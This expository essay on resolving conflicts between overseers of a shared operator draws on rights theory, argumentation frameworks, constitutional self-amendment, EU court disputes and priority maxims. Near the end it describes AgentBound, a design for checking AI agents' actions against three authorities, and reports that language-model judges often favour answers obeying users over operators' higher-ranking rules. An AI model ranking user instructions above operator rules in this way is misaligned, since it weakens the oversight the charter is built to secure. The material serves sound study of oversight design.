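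In the review's example, a florist owes a customer flowers at a wedding and owes a rental agency the immediate return of his delivery van. These duties can conflict because he has promised a delivery that depends on a van he doesn't control. Steiner calls a liberty "naked" if other people have no duty to leave room for it, like the liberty to use a public telephone that someone else may reach first. To prevent such conflicts, he proposes that people owe only what their own holdings can supply.

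Steiner asks to whom anyone would owe a general duty not to make incompatible promises. *The Analytical Foundations of Justice* (1995) answers that a disability could replace the duty. The florist would then lack the power to promise the van twice, so his second promise would not bind him. This suits a charter well, because an order from B that needed A's machines would be void and the operator could ignore it.

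If the charter gives A machines 1 to 40 and B machines 41 to 80, A can stop everything on its half while B runs everything on the other, and the operator can obey both. Each domain must also include whatever its jobs depend on. Steiner recognises that one act can block another indirectly, by using something the other needs first. If B's machines depend on a cooling unit in A's half, A can end B's job without touching any of B's machines.

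### Overlap without conflict

*A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* accepts that separation is sufficient for consistency but denies that it is necessary, because two acts can share physical components and still be possible together. For example, two technicians may each have a right to read the same temperature display at noon, and these rights don't conflict even though they involve the same object at the same time. The shared veto in version 2 is another overlap without conflict.

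Requiring separate domains everywhere would mean giving up the shared veto, one of the few arrangements that let two overseers check the same decision.

In *The Construction of Rights*, Dowding and van Hees (2003) also criticize Steiner, but for a different reason. They think any set of rights consistent enough to satisfy him would be too small to include the rights people actually talk about. A dictator could trivially achieve consistency by assigning every right to herself. They say instead that people can have rights they can't always exercise. For example, everyone may have a right to buy a concert ticket even though there are too few tickets for everyone. The 1996 review gives a similar example from tennis, in which Becker and McEnroe were each free to concede their match, though they could not both concede it.

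This seems right about tickets. Someone who arrives too late is disappointed, but nobody has ordered the box office both to sell him a ticket and to refuse him one. An overseer's ruling gives the operator a duty, so conflicting rulings could require the operator both to do something and not to do it. Consistency therefore matters more in a charter than in the rules for selling tickets.

### Exceptions and outweighed rights

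Few domains have a boundary as clear as the one between machine 40 and machine 41. On the night of the cooling failure, B's job was both research and a source of heat, so a charter that gave machines to A and research to B would have placed it in both domains. The charter's author could write exceptions into each power, or leave both powers broad and let the weightier one prevail when they conflict. Philosophers have debated the same choice for moral rights, often using Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard, eats the food and burns the furniture.

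Shafer-Landau, in *Specifying Absolute Rights*, reduces the puzzle to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. The owner has an exclusive right to use the cabin.
2. So everyone else has a duty not to use it without permission.
3. So it is impermissible for anyone else to use it without permission.
4. But the hiker may use it.

He keeps the two inferences and the fourth claim but rejects the first claim as stated. He holds that the owner's right is absolute but has built-in exceptions, one of which covers emergencies like this, so the hiker has infringed no right. By the same reasoning, B's power over research at the centre would never have included jobs that endanger the machines.

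Brink (2023) argues in *Two Conceptions of Rights* that we use the word "right" in two ways. A contributory right is a weighty reason that usually prevails but can lose to a weightier one. These rights, such as freedom of speech or privacy, are stated in "large print" and can conflict. A resultant right is a verdict about what someone is entitled to once all the reasons have been weighed. These rights are stated in "fine print", with so many qualifications that few people could recite them, and they can't conflict. Shafer-Landau's specified rights are fine-print rights.

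The main evidence for contributory rights is what people owe afterwards, as with the missed dinner in the debate about conflicting duties. In Brink's version of the cabin case, a hunter breaks in to telephone for help for a wounded companion. The two of them then owe the owner an explanation, an apology and compensation for any damage. It is hard to see why they would owe her these things if her right never covered emergencies.

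Shafer-Landau has a good answer about compensation. A driver who fills his tank must pay the station's owner, although he has infringed no right, because the owner's right is only that nobody take his petrol without paying. Infringing a right also doesn't always create a debt, since someone who crosses your lawn to rescue a drowning child owes you nothing. The apology is harder to explain, because nobody apologises to a petrol station for filling up. Shafer-Landau replies that the owner's interests count morally even when they don't amount to a right, which comes close to accepting contributory rights under another name. Brink finds no satisfactory explanation on Shafer-Landau's side.

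A charter's author can use the petrol station's solution and write the conditions into the power itself: "A may stop B's job if the machine room passes forty degrees, and must then give B back the lost hours." These conditions also help the operator. With contributory powers, he would have to decide during the conflict whether B's deadline outweighed the cooling unit, and the charter was supposed to spare him that decision.

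The drawback is that nobody can specify every exception in advance. The philosopher Judith Thomson objected that a defender of specified rights must first work out who should prevail and then define the right to match, so the right doesn't explain the outcome. Shafer-Landau replies that a few general exceptions may cover most cases, and that every rival theory has to do the same weighing at some point. He concedes that an unexpected case can force a revision. Brink adds that a right qualified well enough to prevail in one dispute may still be overridden in another.

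The 1996 review considers it normal for exact borders to emerge from disputes, as they usually do, because judges refine rights where people have actually come into conflict and leave theoretical conflicts alone. Steiner regards an adjudicator who sets the borders after the event as a nightmare. Which view is right for a charter depends mainly on how much damage the first conflict would do. Two neighbours disputing a hedge can tolerate a slow court, but the centre could lose its machines before anyone had settled the borders. Learning from disputes also requires a judge, and a charter with two equal overseers may not have one.

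### Norm curtailment in software

Programs can do some of this redrafting automatically. *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, by Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, describes a system in which each norm specifies who it binds, which act it concerns, a range of values for the act, and when it is in force. The program looks for values that fall under both a prohibition and an obligation or permission at the same time. If it finds any, it narrows ("curtails") one of the norms until the two no longer overlap.

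Their worked example concerns the placing of a sensor on a grid with coordinates X and Y:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation to place the sensor | 10 to 50 | 5 to 45 |
| Prohibition on placing it | 5 to 60 | 15 to 40 |
| Overlap | 10 to 50 | 15 to 40 |

To curtail the prohibition, the program takes each limit of the obligation, reverses it, and adds it to a copy of the prohibition:

- X below 10 leaves a strip with X from 5 up to 10.
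- X above 50 leaves a strip with X from just over 50 to 60.
- Y below 5 leaves nothing, because the prohibition starts at 15.
- Y above 45 leaves nothing, because the prohibition ends at 40.

Two narrow prohibitions, each with Y from 15 to 40, replace the original one, reducing the total prohibited area from 1,375 square units to 375. Restricting the obligation instead would have reduced its area from 1,600 square units to 600, leaving one strip below the prohibited area and another above it.

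The geometry doesn't determine which norm to curtail, so Kollingbaum and colleagues leave that to separate policies. Their sample policy curtails a prohibition that is older than the permission it conflicts with. This is a priority rule that ranks the two norms, which contradicts premise 4. The program applies this rule first, then uses the result to draw the border that makes premise 2 false.

The border can also move back when someone withdraws a norm. The program keeps a history of the norms, so it returns to the state before the withdrawn norm arrived and adds the later ones again. If the obligation to place the sensor ends, the prohibition again covers the cases it lost to that obligation.

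Some of this cutting may be unnecessary. The method treats the obligation as covering every position in its rectangle, but Kollingbaum and colleagues acknowledge that an obligation usually requires doing something once, at one of the possible values. On that reading, an agent can comply with both original norms by placing the sensor at X = 20 and Y = 10, even though the rectangles overlap.

### When the disputed act is an override

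Mutual oversight is a harder test. Suppose the charter gives A authority over everything B does, and gives B authority over everything A does. Leaving joint acts aside, each act has one author, so no act lies in both domains. The division looks perfect until the overseers disagree about a job:

| Act | Domain it falls in | Job's status if nothing follows |
|---|---|---|
| B starts a job | A's | Permitted |
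| A forbids the job | B's | Forbidden |
| B cancels A's prohibition | A's | Permitted |
| A cancels B's cancellation | B's | Forbidden |

Both overseers stay within their own domains. B may rule on A's prohibition, and A may rule on B's cancellation, because each is an action by the other overseer. The dispute has moved from the job to a ruling, and then to a ruling on that ruling, and the operator still doesn't know whether the job may run.

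The charter divides acts according to who performs them, but a ruling changes the status of other acts. When B cancels A's ruling, B's own job becomes lawful again. B's authority over A therefore gives B authority over itself, which the charter was meant to reserve for A. Both overseers can now change the status of the same job, so premise 2 is true after all.

A list of physical components would not reveal the problem, because A and B type their orders on separate terminals. Steiner's way of telling acts apart works best for liberties and duties concerning things. *The Analytical Foundations of Justice* criticises him for running these together with powers, which Hohfeld had kept apart. A brief, local use of a power can change the position of someone miles away. For example, the law sometimes allows a person holding another's goods to sell them and pass good title to the buyer.

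Version 3 didn't have this problem because its overseers ruled only on each other's status and couldn't cancel rulings. Where overseers can cancel rulings, the charter's author needs to check what else each ruling counts as. The program that Kollingbaum and colleagues describe uses a list of statements that one act counts as another. Suppose the charter permits B to cancel A's rulings and forbids B to authorise its own jobs. If the list includes "cancelling a prohibition on one's own job counts as authorising it", the program will detect the conflict.

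One repair is to place each overseer's overrides outside the other's domain. Wong argues in *Compossible Rights Must Restrict Speech* that a right to speak that everyone holds equally cannot include a right to silence other speakers, because the same right would then both permit and forbid the interference. By similar reasoning, if two overseers have equal powers to override, neither power can extend to the other's overrides. If A uses its power to forbid B's job, B may not cancel the prohibition.

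This is consistent, but it leaves nobody to correct an overseer that abuses its power to override. It also depends heavily on how actions are classified. If B deletes A's prohibition while tidying the database, someone has to decide whether that was maintenance or an override. Wong says his argument doesn't settle disputes over where one right ends and another begins. An author who would rather let the overrides continue needs a rule for determining the combined effect of a chain of overrides.

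### Who decides where the border runs

If A and B may each decide the limits of their own domains, the centre has the same problem as in version 1, except that A and B can now disagree about the border between their domains instead of the job. German lawyers call the authority to settle such limits *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the competence to decide on competence. In 2020, two of the most powerful courts in Europe disagreed about which of them had it.

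The member states of the European Union have given it certain powers and kept the rest. In the countries that use the euro, the Union controls monetary policy, while economic policy remains largely national. In 2015 the European Central Bank began its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), under which it and the national central banks bought more than two trillion euros of government and other public bonds over the next five years. Complainants in Germany argued that the bank had strayed into economic policy. The German Federal Constitutional Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in December 2018 that the programme was lawful.

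On 5 May 2020 the German court rejected that answer. It held that the European Central Bank had not shown that it had weighed the programme's economic effects against its monetary aims. It also found the Court of Justice's review of this point so inadequate that the 2018 judgment exceeded the Union's powers. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part within three months unless the European Central Bank showed that the programme was proportionate. Three days later the Court of Justice said in a statement that it alone could rule that an act of a Union institution breached Union law.

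Both courts could cite their founding texts. The treaties make the Court of Justice responsible for interpreting Union law, which would differ from country to country if every national court could set aside a Union act. The German court reasoned that Union law applies in Germany because the German parliament approved the treaties, and that the constitution did not allow parliament to approve a Union that could expand its own powers. The dispute had also escalated in the same way as the quarrel over B's job. The Court of Justice ruled on the central bank's act, and the German court then ruled on that ruling. The Bundesbank was in the operator's position, because Union law required it to take part while the German judgment required it to prepare to stop.

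The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick had described this kind of standoff in *Questioning Sovereignty* (1999). He treated the Union and its member states as distinct legal orders that interact without a common superior. Each has a highest court with the last word on its own rules, so two courts can give opposite answers that are each correct within their own order. MacCormick saw no logical contradiction in this, only a practical difficulty for anyone bound by both. His account therefore has the same limitation as labelling each ruling with its source. He also proposed a way out through international law, because the states are bound by their treaties and could take a deadlock to an international tribunal. That would work only if both courts accepted the tribunal's authority, which would make it their common superior in that dispute.

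No tribunal decided the PSPP dispute. In June 2020 the European Central Bank's governing council discussed the programme's proportionality, and the bank let the Bundesbank pass internal documents to the German government and parliament. In July parliament declared itself satisfied, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. The German court rejected applications to enforce its judgment in April 2021. That June the European Commission opened proceedings against Germany for breaching EU law. It closed them in December, after the German government affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do everything in its power to prevent a repetition.

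The government could not make that promise on behalf of an independent court. In December 2022 the Constitutional Court dismissed a challenge to the Union's borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund, but only after deciding for itself that the Union had not manifestly exceeded its powers.

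## Overriding an override

The third premise of the five-premise argument is that both rulings are valid. If A and B can cancel each other's rulings, as they did in the quarrel over B's job, the operator has to work out which rulings are valid before he can tell whether they conflict.

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a method for a similar problem in debates, where one argument can undermine another. The method ignores what the arguments say and records only which argument attacks which. For overseers, we can draw each ruling as a point, with an arrow to any ruling it is meant to void. An arrow has an effect only if the ruling it starts from is itself valid. With "voids" in place of "attacks", Dung's terms are:

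- A set of rulings is conflict-free if no ruling in the set voids a ruling in the set.
- A set defends a ruling if it contains a ruling against every ruling that voids it.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A preferred set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- A stable set is a conflict-free set whose members void every ruling outside it.
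- To build the grounded set, start with the rulings that nothing voids, add the rulings they defend, and repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The operator would most like a single stable set, because it settles every ruling. A ruling belongs to a stable set exactly when no other member voids it. Preferred and grounded sets can leave some rulings undecided.

### Chains

The quarrel over B's job was a chain of three rulings:

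1. A forbids the job.
2. B cancels A's prohibition.
3. A cancels B's cancellation.

Nothing voids ruling 3, so it stands and ruling 2 is void. Ruling 1, A's prohibition, therefore stands too, and the job is forbidden. If B now cancels ruling 3, ruling 2 becomes valid, ruling 1 becomes void, and the job is permitted again. The last ruling in a chain always stands, and the rulings before it are alternately void and valid, so A's prohibition stands whenever the chain has an odd number of rulings.

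Dung proves that there is exactly one answer if the graph contains no endless sequence of rulings in which each voids the one before it. The grounded set is then stable and is the only preferred set. If the number of rulings is finite, this condition means that the arrows never form a circle, so a charter that lets overseers void only rulings already made always meets it.

But the answer lasts only until somebody adds another ruling. Dung sums up argument with an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". A losing overseer therefore always has a reason to reply. Two programs could exchange thousands of cancellations a minute, and the job's status would change each time.

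The alternation also depends on how cancellation works. In England before 1850, if Parliament repealed an Act that had repealed an earlier one, the earlier Act came back into force, according to *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015). A charter could instead make every valid cancellation permanent. Under that rule, A's original prohibition would still be gone after ruling 3, and A would have to issue a new one. Dung's graphs fit the old English rule, so a charter with permanent cancellations needs a different model.

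### Two orders that void each other

Suppose that at two o'clock A orders the operator to stop the job and to treat every order from B that night as void. At the same moment, B orders him to run the job and to treat every order from A as void. There is now an arrow in each direction, and the operator can defend three evaluations:

- Only A's order stands. It voids B's order, and no valid order voids it.
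- Only B's order stands, for the same reason with the names exchanged.
- Neither stands, because neither has a better claim than the other.

In Dung's terms, A's order alone is a preferred and stable set, and so is B's. The grounded set is empty. Dung's example is the "Nixon diamond". Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests he was not a pacifist, but he was also a Quaker, which suggests he was.

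No evaluation lets both orders stand, so premise 3 is false and the original contradiction does not arise. But the operator still has to choose an evaluation, and the graph provides no basis for choosing between A and B, because it would look the same if they exchanged names. Voiding both orders treats A and B alike, but then each order fails even though no valid order voids it. Voiding both also produces the outcome B wanted, because the job was already running at two o'clock and keeps running if neither order is valid.

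A ruling from outside the circle can settle the matter. Dung describes an argument between two people whose countries are at war. One blames the other's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise his own. The other replies that the refusal is mutual. Neither can win at this point. The first speaker then calls the other government a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If nobody answers this new argument, it defeats the reply and the first speaker wins. Similarly, a third overseer, C, could void B's order and leave A's standing, provided nobody could void C's ruling.

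### Three overseers in a ring

An author who doesn't want anyone to have unchecked power might put C under supervision too. Suppose A can void B's orders, B can void C's, and C can void A's. If only two of them rule, it is always clear whose order prevails. The difficulty comes when all three use their powers at once:

1. Suppose A's order stands. Then B's is void.
2. With B's order void, nothing valid voids C's, so C's order stands.
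3. C's order voids A's, which contradicts the supposition.
4. Suppose instead that A's order is void. Only C's order could have voided it, so C's order stands.
5. For C's order to stand, B's must be void, and only A's order could have voided it. So A's order stands after all, which is another contradiction.

The three orders have no stable set, and their only admissible set is empty, so the operator can at best treat all three as undecided. Adding C made things worse, because the original pair had two ways to settle every order. A fourth overseer would restore two stable sets, each containing every second order around the ring, but the operator would again have no way to choose between them.

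Dung's general result explains why odd and even rings differ. A stable set exists if no ruling can be reached from another, or from itself, by both an odd and an even number of arrows. A ring of three fails this condition because going round once takes three steps and going round twice takes six.

Dung also gives an example about marriage, in which one person loves a second, the second loves a third, and the third loves the first. Any couple among them is unstable, because one partner would rather be with the person left out, who would accept. Dung concludes that a model with no stable set may still be correct, because the situation it describes may be troubled. The person who draws the graph may therefore have made no mistake, but whoever writes a charter creates the situation and can change it.

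Courts sometimes find a ring of this kind in legislation. *Self-Reference in Law* (Suber, 1999) describes an estate in which one creditor has priority over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Judges still divide such estates by departing from a literal reading of the rules. Suber observes that the same rules in software would produce something like an infinite loop. An operator that is a program may not have a judge's freedom to depart from its instructions, so its charter needs to provide a way out of the ring.

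### The no-no paradox

The pair of mutually voiding orders closely resembles the no-no paradox, named by the philosopher Roy Sorensen. Two sentences each read "The neighbouring sentence is not true." Since they are exactly alike, they ought to have the same truth value, but *Truthmaker Gaps and the No-No Paradox* explains why they can't. If both are true, then the neighbour of each is not true, so neither is true. If both are false, then the neighbour of each is true, so both are true. One must therefore be true and the other false, although nothing distinguishes them.

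Sorensen accepts this result and holds that one sentence is true though nothing in the world makes it true. *The No-No Paradox Is a Paradox* (2011) rejects his view and argues that, under a suitable theory of truth, the pair is as paradoxical as the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." Woodbridge and Armour-Garb call the two sentences the "open pair" and consider them defective but not paradoxical. Giving the sentences opposite values avoids inconsistency, but there are two ways to do so and nothing determines which is right. The ring of three also has a counterpart, found in the University of Pittsburgh's *Paradox*. The first of three sentences calls the second false, the second calls the third false, and the third calls the first false, and no assignment of truth values is consistent.

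Sorensen's answer would be of little use to the operator, because one order would be valid but he could never find out which. Orders are easier to deal with than sentences because a charter can specify which orders are valid, whereas nobody can make a sentence true by decree. A charter can also declare both orders void. The two sentences cannot both be untrue, because each would then correctly describe the other and so be true.

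### Amending the rule that confers a power

An overseer might also try to change the rule that gives it or the other overseer its power. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that a constitution cannot validly amend its own amendment clause. Suber, in *Self-Application*, simplifies the argument to an inference, which might look like this for a charter that the centre's staff can amend:

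1. An amendment is valid if and only if three-quarters of the staff approve it.
2. Three-quarters of the staff have approved a new amendment clause.
3. So the new clause is valid, which means that an amendment is valid if and only if more than half of the staff approve it.

An amendment with 60 per cent support would be valid under line 3 and invalid under line 1. The conclusion therefore contradicts a premise, which cannot happen in a valid inference from consistent premises.

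Ross answers the objection that the two clauses apply at different times by arguing that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old clause has to be a premise in the argument for the new one. Afonso da Silva (2004), in *A Fossilised Constitution?*, reports Ross's comparison with a father who tells his son to stop obeying him. If the son becomes independent because his father said so, he is still obeying, and his father could end his independence with another order.

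Ross also thought that sentences about themselves were meaningless. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of Ross's view in 1964. Hart gave the example of a clause that forbids amendments to anything in its section, including itself. Such a clause has a clear meaning because it also refers to other things. Hart added that legislators exercise a power when they make a new rule, and it isn't clear why this should have to follow the rules of deduction. This seems right, because the operator's duty to stop the job began when A gave an order, and nobody had to deduce the order from the charter.

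Ross allowed for amendment clauses to change by proposing an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the constitution: obey the present amending authority until it names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Afonso da Silva repeats an objection by the philosopher Norbert Hoerster, who imagined settlers on a desert island whose descendants replace the amendment clause 99 times. The 101st generation would care only about which clause their community now accepts, and might not know the founders' rule.

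Suber's main reply is that legal practice does not support Ross. By his count, 47 American states have amended their amendment clauses, and no court has ever struck down such a change. Opponents of these changes had every incentive to call them contradictory, but none did. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber argues that law ultimately gets its authority from acceptance by citizens and officials, so people can accept an amendment even if a logician finds a contradiction in it. He adds that if every valid law had to follow from an earlier valid law, each would need an infinite series of earlier laws, and no law would be valid.

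Afonso da Silva also rejects Ross's unwritten rule, but he denies that a legislature can validly change the limits on its own amending power, because a higher authority gave it that power. If people accept such a change anyway, he regards it as a legal break that starts a new chain of authority. Suber better explains what American states have done. But his answer depends on people accepting the result, and two equal overseers who dispute each other's powers may not accept the same result.

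### Two bodies that amend each other's charters

Suppose that A and B have separate charters, and each may amend the other's but not its own. A single amendment doesn't produce Ross's contradiction, because A acts under its own charter and changes only B's. Suber calls it "mediate self-amendment" when several rules must work together to change one of themselves. The two charters come close to this when we treat them as one system.

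A can still improve its own position indirectly, as B did when it cancelled A's prohibition on B's job. For example, A can make its own charter immune from B by deleting B's power to amend it.

If both overseers make such an amendment at midnight, the result depends on which charters the operator checks the amendments against. Under the charters in force just before midnight, both amendments are valid, and afterwards neither overseer can amend anything. If each amendment must also be valid under the charters as changed by the other, each voids the other, and the operator has the same three evaluations as before. Version 3 avoided this problem by assuming that both overseers keep their powers until they have ruled. A charter should state that assumption.

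Hart's distinction between two kinds of unlimited power suggests another safeguard. A parliament with "self-embracing" power can permanently limit its own power, while one with "continuing" power can make any law except one that permanently limits its power. The author could similarly let A and B amend everything in each other's charters except the clauses that confer the amending powers. This would prevent A and B from removing each other's amending powers, but also from repairing those clauses if they turned out to be badly written.

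### Stopping the chain

One way to stop a chain of overrides is to limit the number of levels. An order about the job has level 1, an override may void only rulings at levels below its own, and no level may exceed a fixed maximum. Overrides can't form a circle, because each one voids only rulings below it. Ross's unwritten rule similarly puts the authority for changing the amendment clause one level above the clause.

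The choice of maximum level can decide which overseer prevails. In the dispute over B's job, A's prohibition has level 1, B's cancellation has level 2 and A's reply has level 3. B's decision is final if the maximum is two, and A's is final if it is three. Allowing both overseers to rule at the top level would remove this advantage, but A could then cancel a ruling while B confirmed it. Neither could void the other's decision, so both would be valid and premise 3 would be true again.

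The charter could instead make one body's rulings final, which would also settle a ring if that body stood outside it. That body would need authority to decide the limits of its own jurisdiction. Otherwise, Suber points out, another court would have to answer every challenge to a court's jurisdiction, and a determined advocate could keep making such challenges indefinitely. However, nobody could correct the final body's mistakes, and if A or B were that body, the two would no longer be equal.

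A ban on overriding an override allows only two levels, an order and its override. It works even when both overseers act at once. Suppose A orders the job to stop and cancels B's order, while B orders it to run and cancels A's. Neither cancellation can be overridden, so both orders fail and the job returns to its default. If neither overseer cancels the other's order, both orders remain valid and the operator still faces the original conflict.

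Under this ban, each overseer can block the other's orders but cannot protect its own. This is dangerous when doing nothing causes harm. On the night of the cooling failure, the job was already running, so B could have let the machines overheat by cancelling A's order to stop it.

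## Priority rules

The fourth of the argument's five premises is that neither ruling outranks the other. A charter can make this premise false by including a priority rule, which determines which of two incompatible rulings counts. If A outranked B, the operator would have stopped the job when the cooling unit failed, and B could not have kept it running by cancelling A's order. B's order to run the job would still have been valid, but it would have given way to A's order and taken effect again if A had withdrawn that order.

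### Working down a ranking

Logicians handle ranked rulings with default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980. A default rule lets someone draw a conclusion as long as nothing they already accept rules it out. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, point out that applying the same defaults in different orders can lead to contradictory results. To prevent this, some systems fix the order in advance, an approach they credit to the philosopher John Horty. For overseers' rulings, the procedure goes like this:

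1. List the rulings in force whose conditions are met.
2. Sort them from highest rank to lowest.
3. Start a list of accepted statements with the known facts, such as the fact that the job cannot both run and stop.
4. Take the highest ruling left. If it is consistent with everything accepted so far, accept it. Otherwise set it aside.
5. Repeat until no rulings are left.

Suppose that in version 1 A ranks above B, and that each gives two separate orders on the night of the cooling failure.

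| Ruling | Consistent with what the operator has accepted? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A: stop the job | Yes | Accept |
| A: save the log | Yes | Accept |
| B: run the job | No | Set aside |
| B: email the research group | Yes | Accept |

If A ranks above B, B loses only the order that conflicts with A's. On the night of the data error, when A permitted the job and B forbade it, the operator would accept A's permission first and then disregard B's ban. If B ranked higher, B's ban would apply.

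The fourth step compares each ruling with everything accepted so far. If three overseers each rule out a different one of three clusters, the operator accepts the first two rulings, sets the third aside and runs the job on the cluster that the lowest-ranked overseer wanted to exclude. A program that compared rulings only in pairs would find no conflict. Santos, Zahn and colleagues report in *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems* that every detection method in their survey compares only two norms at a time.

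Orders with conditions are harder. Suppose A ranks highest, a third overseer C comes next, and B is lowest:

- A: if the job runs, switch on the spare cooler.
- C: leave the spare cooler off.
- B: run the job.

A's order doesn't apply at first, because nobody has yet established that the job will run. The operator therefore accepts C's order and then B's. Now A's order applies, but it conflicts with C's, which he has already accepted. So he runs the job with the cooler off, disobeying only A, the highest overseer.

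Horty discusses a puzzle of this form about three army officers. *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* (2011) gives a symbolic example with the same structure and finds two consistent results, which here would mean running the job with the cooler on or with it off. For a charter, not running the job seems safer than either. The operator can treat A's order as a constraint from the start, accepting "if the job runs, the cooler is on" before considering the other orders. Once he also accepts C's order, B's order to run the job conflicts with what he has accepted, so he sets it aside and obeys both of the higher overseers.

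### The three legal maxims

Someone still has to decide which ruling ranks higher. Lawyers have three old maxims for this, and Olson and colleagues note that designers of multi-agent systems commonly use the same ones:

- *Lex superior*: the rule from the higher source prevails, as a constitution prevails over a statute.
- *Lex specialis*: the more specific rule prevails, so "no jobs on Sundays, except backups" lets backups run.
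- *Lex posterior*: the later rule prevails.

Olson and colleagues illustrate the third with a sister who says, "You must help cook on Monday", and later, "You cannot help cook in the morning". They prove that in their logic the later statement prevails wherever the two overlap, here on Monday morning, and the duty to help on Monday afternoon remains.

They also argue that some of the conflicts people settle with the second maxim aren't conflicts. If the sister says that you must cook on Monday but that helping her cook that morning is optional, you can do your duty by cooking in some other way. Similarly, an order to run a job tonight doesn't conflict with a ruling that the use of cluster 1 is optional, provided another cluster is free.

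The maxim that a later rule overrides an earlier one can conflict with the maxim that a specific rule overrides a general one. In 1934 the US Congress gave Native Americans preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and in 1972 it banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. Non-Native employees of the bureau argued that the later law had ended the preference. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument, holding that a general law does not displace a specific one, whichever came first, unless Congress clearly intends it to.

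A charter could adopt a fixed order among the maxims: compare sources first, then specificity, then dates. This looks complete, but it can still fail. Suppose overseers of equal rank make three rulings in one week:

- Monday: weather simulations must run on cluster 1.
- Tuesday: jobs longer than ten hours must run on cluster 2.
- Wednesday: all simulations must run on cluster 3.

A twelve-hour weather simulation falls under all three rulings. Monday's ruling takes priority over Wednesday's because it is more specific. Wednesday's takes priority over Tuesday's, and Tuesday's over Monday's, because neither ruling in each pair is more specific and the later one prevails. The ranking is circular, so the operator has no highest ruling to start from.

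*Declarative Representation of Revision Strategies* identifies the same danger in default logic, where a set of preferences can be impossible to satisfy and so leave no preferred result. If there is no circle, a finite list always has a ruling that no other outranks. The operator can find one by starting with any ruling and repeatedly moving to one that outranks it. He must eventually stop, because he can never return to a ruling he has left. The simplest safeguard against circles is to give every ruling a number and compare only the numbers, much like the levels that stop a chain of overrides.

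### Rules for overseers of equal rank

If A and B have equal rank, the priority rule has to depend on something other than who gave the order. Four such rules are common.

**A mandatory ban overrides a permission.** In *Policy Conflict Analysis in Distributed System Management*, Moffett and Sloman (1993) consider an accounts supervisor who is both permitted and forbidden to sign payment cheques. They warn that an automated system with no way to resolve this conflict could deadlock. Their solution for computer access has three levels: a default ban on everything that nobody has authorised, explicit permissions that override the default, and mandatory bans that override the permissions. A colleague may therefore read a file if its owner allows it, unless a security rule forbids it.

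AgentBound, a design for supervising AI agents, extends this idea to three authorities. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, have each authority judge every action before the agent carries it out:

- Delegated authorisation covers what the agent may access and spend.
- A "constitution" signed by the agent's owner covers how the agent should behave.
- A contract from the site where the action will take effect covers what the action does and whether anyone can reverse it.

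Each authority can return permit, review or deny, and the most restrictive result applies. In an example from Kaul and colleagues, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. The authorisation permits it, but the constitution requires review, so the agent must wait for a person to approve. The agent must meet the conditions set by all three authorities, and no authority can override another's denial. If the authorisation had denied the launch, the person's approval could not override that either. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results, and the design protects only against actions that pass through its checkpoint.

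The rule that a ban beats a permission depends heavily on how the charter describes the act, because an order to run a job is also a ban on stopping it. On the night of the cooling failure, A banned running the job and B banned stopping it, so the rule favours neither. AgentBound has the same weakness. If an agent asks to halt an overspending campaign, a single denial keeps the campaign going. An author who wants caution to win has to state in the charter which act is cautious.

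**The first order wins.** European Union law uses this rule between courts. When the parties bring the same civil dispute before courts in two member states, the second court must wait until the first has decided whether it has jurisdiction. This prevents contradictory judgments, but it rewards whoever sues first. In *Gasser v MISAT*, an Italian company sued its Austrian supplier in Rome. The supplier later sued in Austria, relying on a clause in its invoices that gave Austrian courts jurisdiction. The Court of Justice held in 2003 that the Austrian court had to wait, even if Italian courts were generally slow. Lawyers call the tactic of rushing to a slow court the "Italian torpedo". Since 2015, a court has been able to go first if the parties agreed that it alone should hear their disputes.

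This rule would be dangerous for the computing centre. B could order the job to run at midnight, which would block any stop order A might give at two o'clock, when A would know more.

**The last order wins.** This rule lets an overseer respond to new information. Airbus uses it for the sidesticks pilots use to steer most of its airliners. The two sticks move independently. If both pilots move their sticks at once, the computers add the two movements, so one pilot pulling back and the other pushing forward can cancel each other out. To prevent this, either pilot can press a takeover button that disconnects the other's stick. If both press, the last to press has control.

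The rule always settles who has control, but not for how long. Air France flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 and crashed, killing all 228 people aboard. According to the final report by the French investigators, the BEA, the pilot on the left took priority during the stall, and the pilot on the right took it back almost immediately without announcing it. The rule determined which stick the computers obeyed at every moment, but the crew had no settled plan for who was flying.

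**An arbiter decides.** France has separate hierarchies of ordinary and administrative courts, and a special court, the *Tribunal des conflits*, decides which of them has jurisdiction over a case. The highest court in each hierarchy supplies half of its members. Until 2015 the minister of justice could break a tie, but now the court rehears the case with more judges. An arbiter can weigh the particular case, which the other three rules don't allow. But it needs time, and the charter must define the limits of its authority or the overseers will dispute those instead.

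The evidence so far is discouraging for using a language model to settle these conflicts, although it would be fast enough to rule at two in the morning. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models as judges of other models' answers, including many cases in which the operator's instructions conflicted with the user's. On these cases, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing because they tended to prefer answers that obeyed the user and broke the operator's higher-ranking rule.

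### Does ranking end mutual oversight?

Two agents, A and B, are supposed to check each other. If A outranks B on everything, B can still rule wherever A has not, but A can defeat any check that B attempts, so nobody can hold A to account. Putting a third agent, C, above A would provide a check on A but leave C without one.

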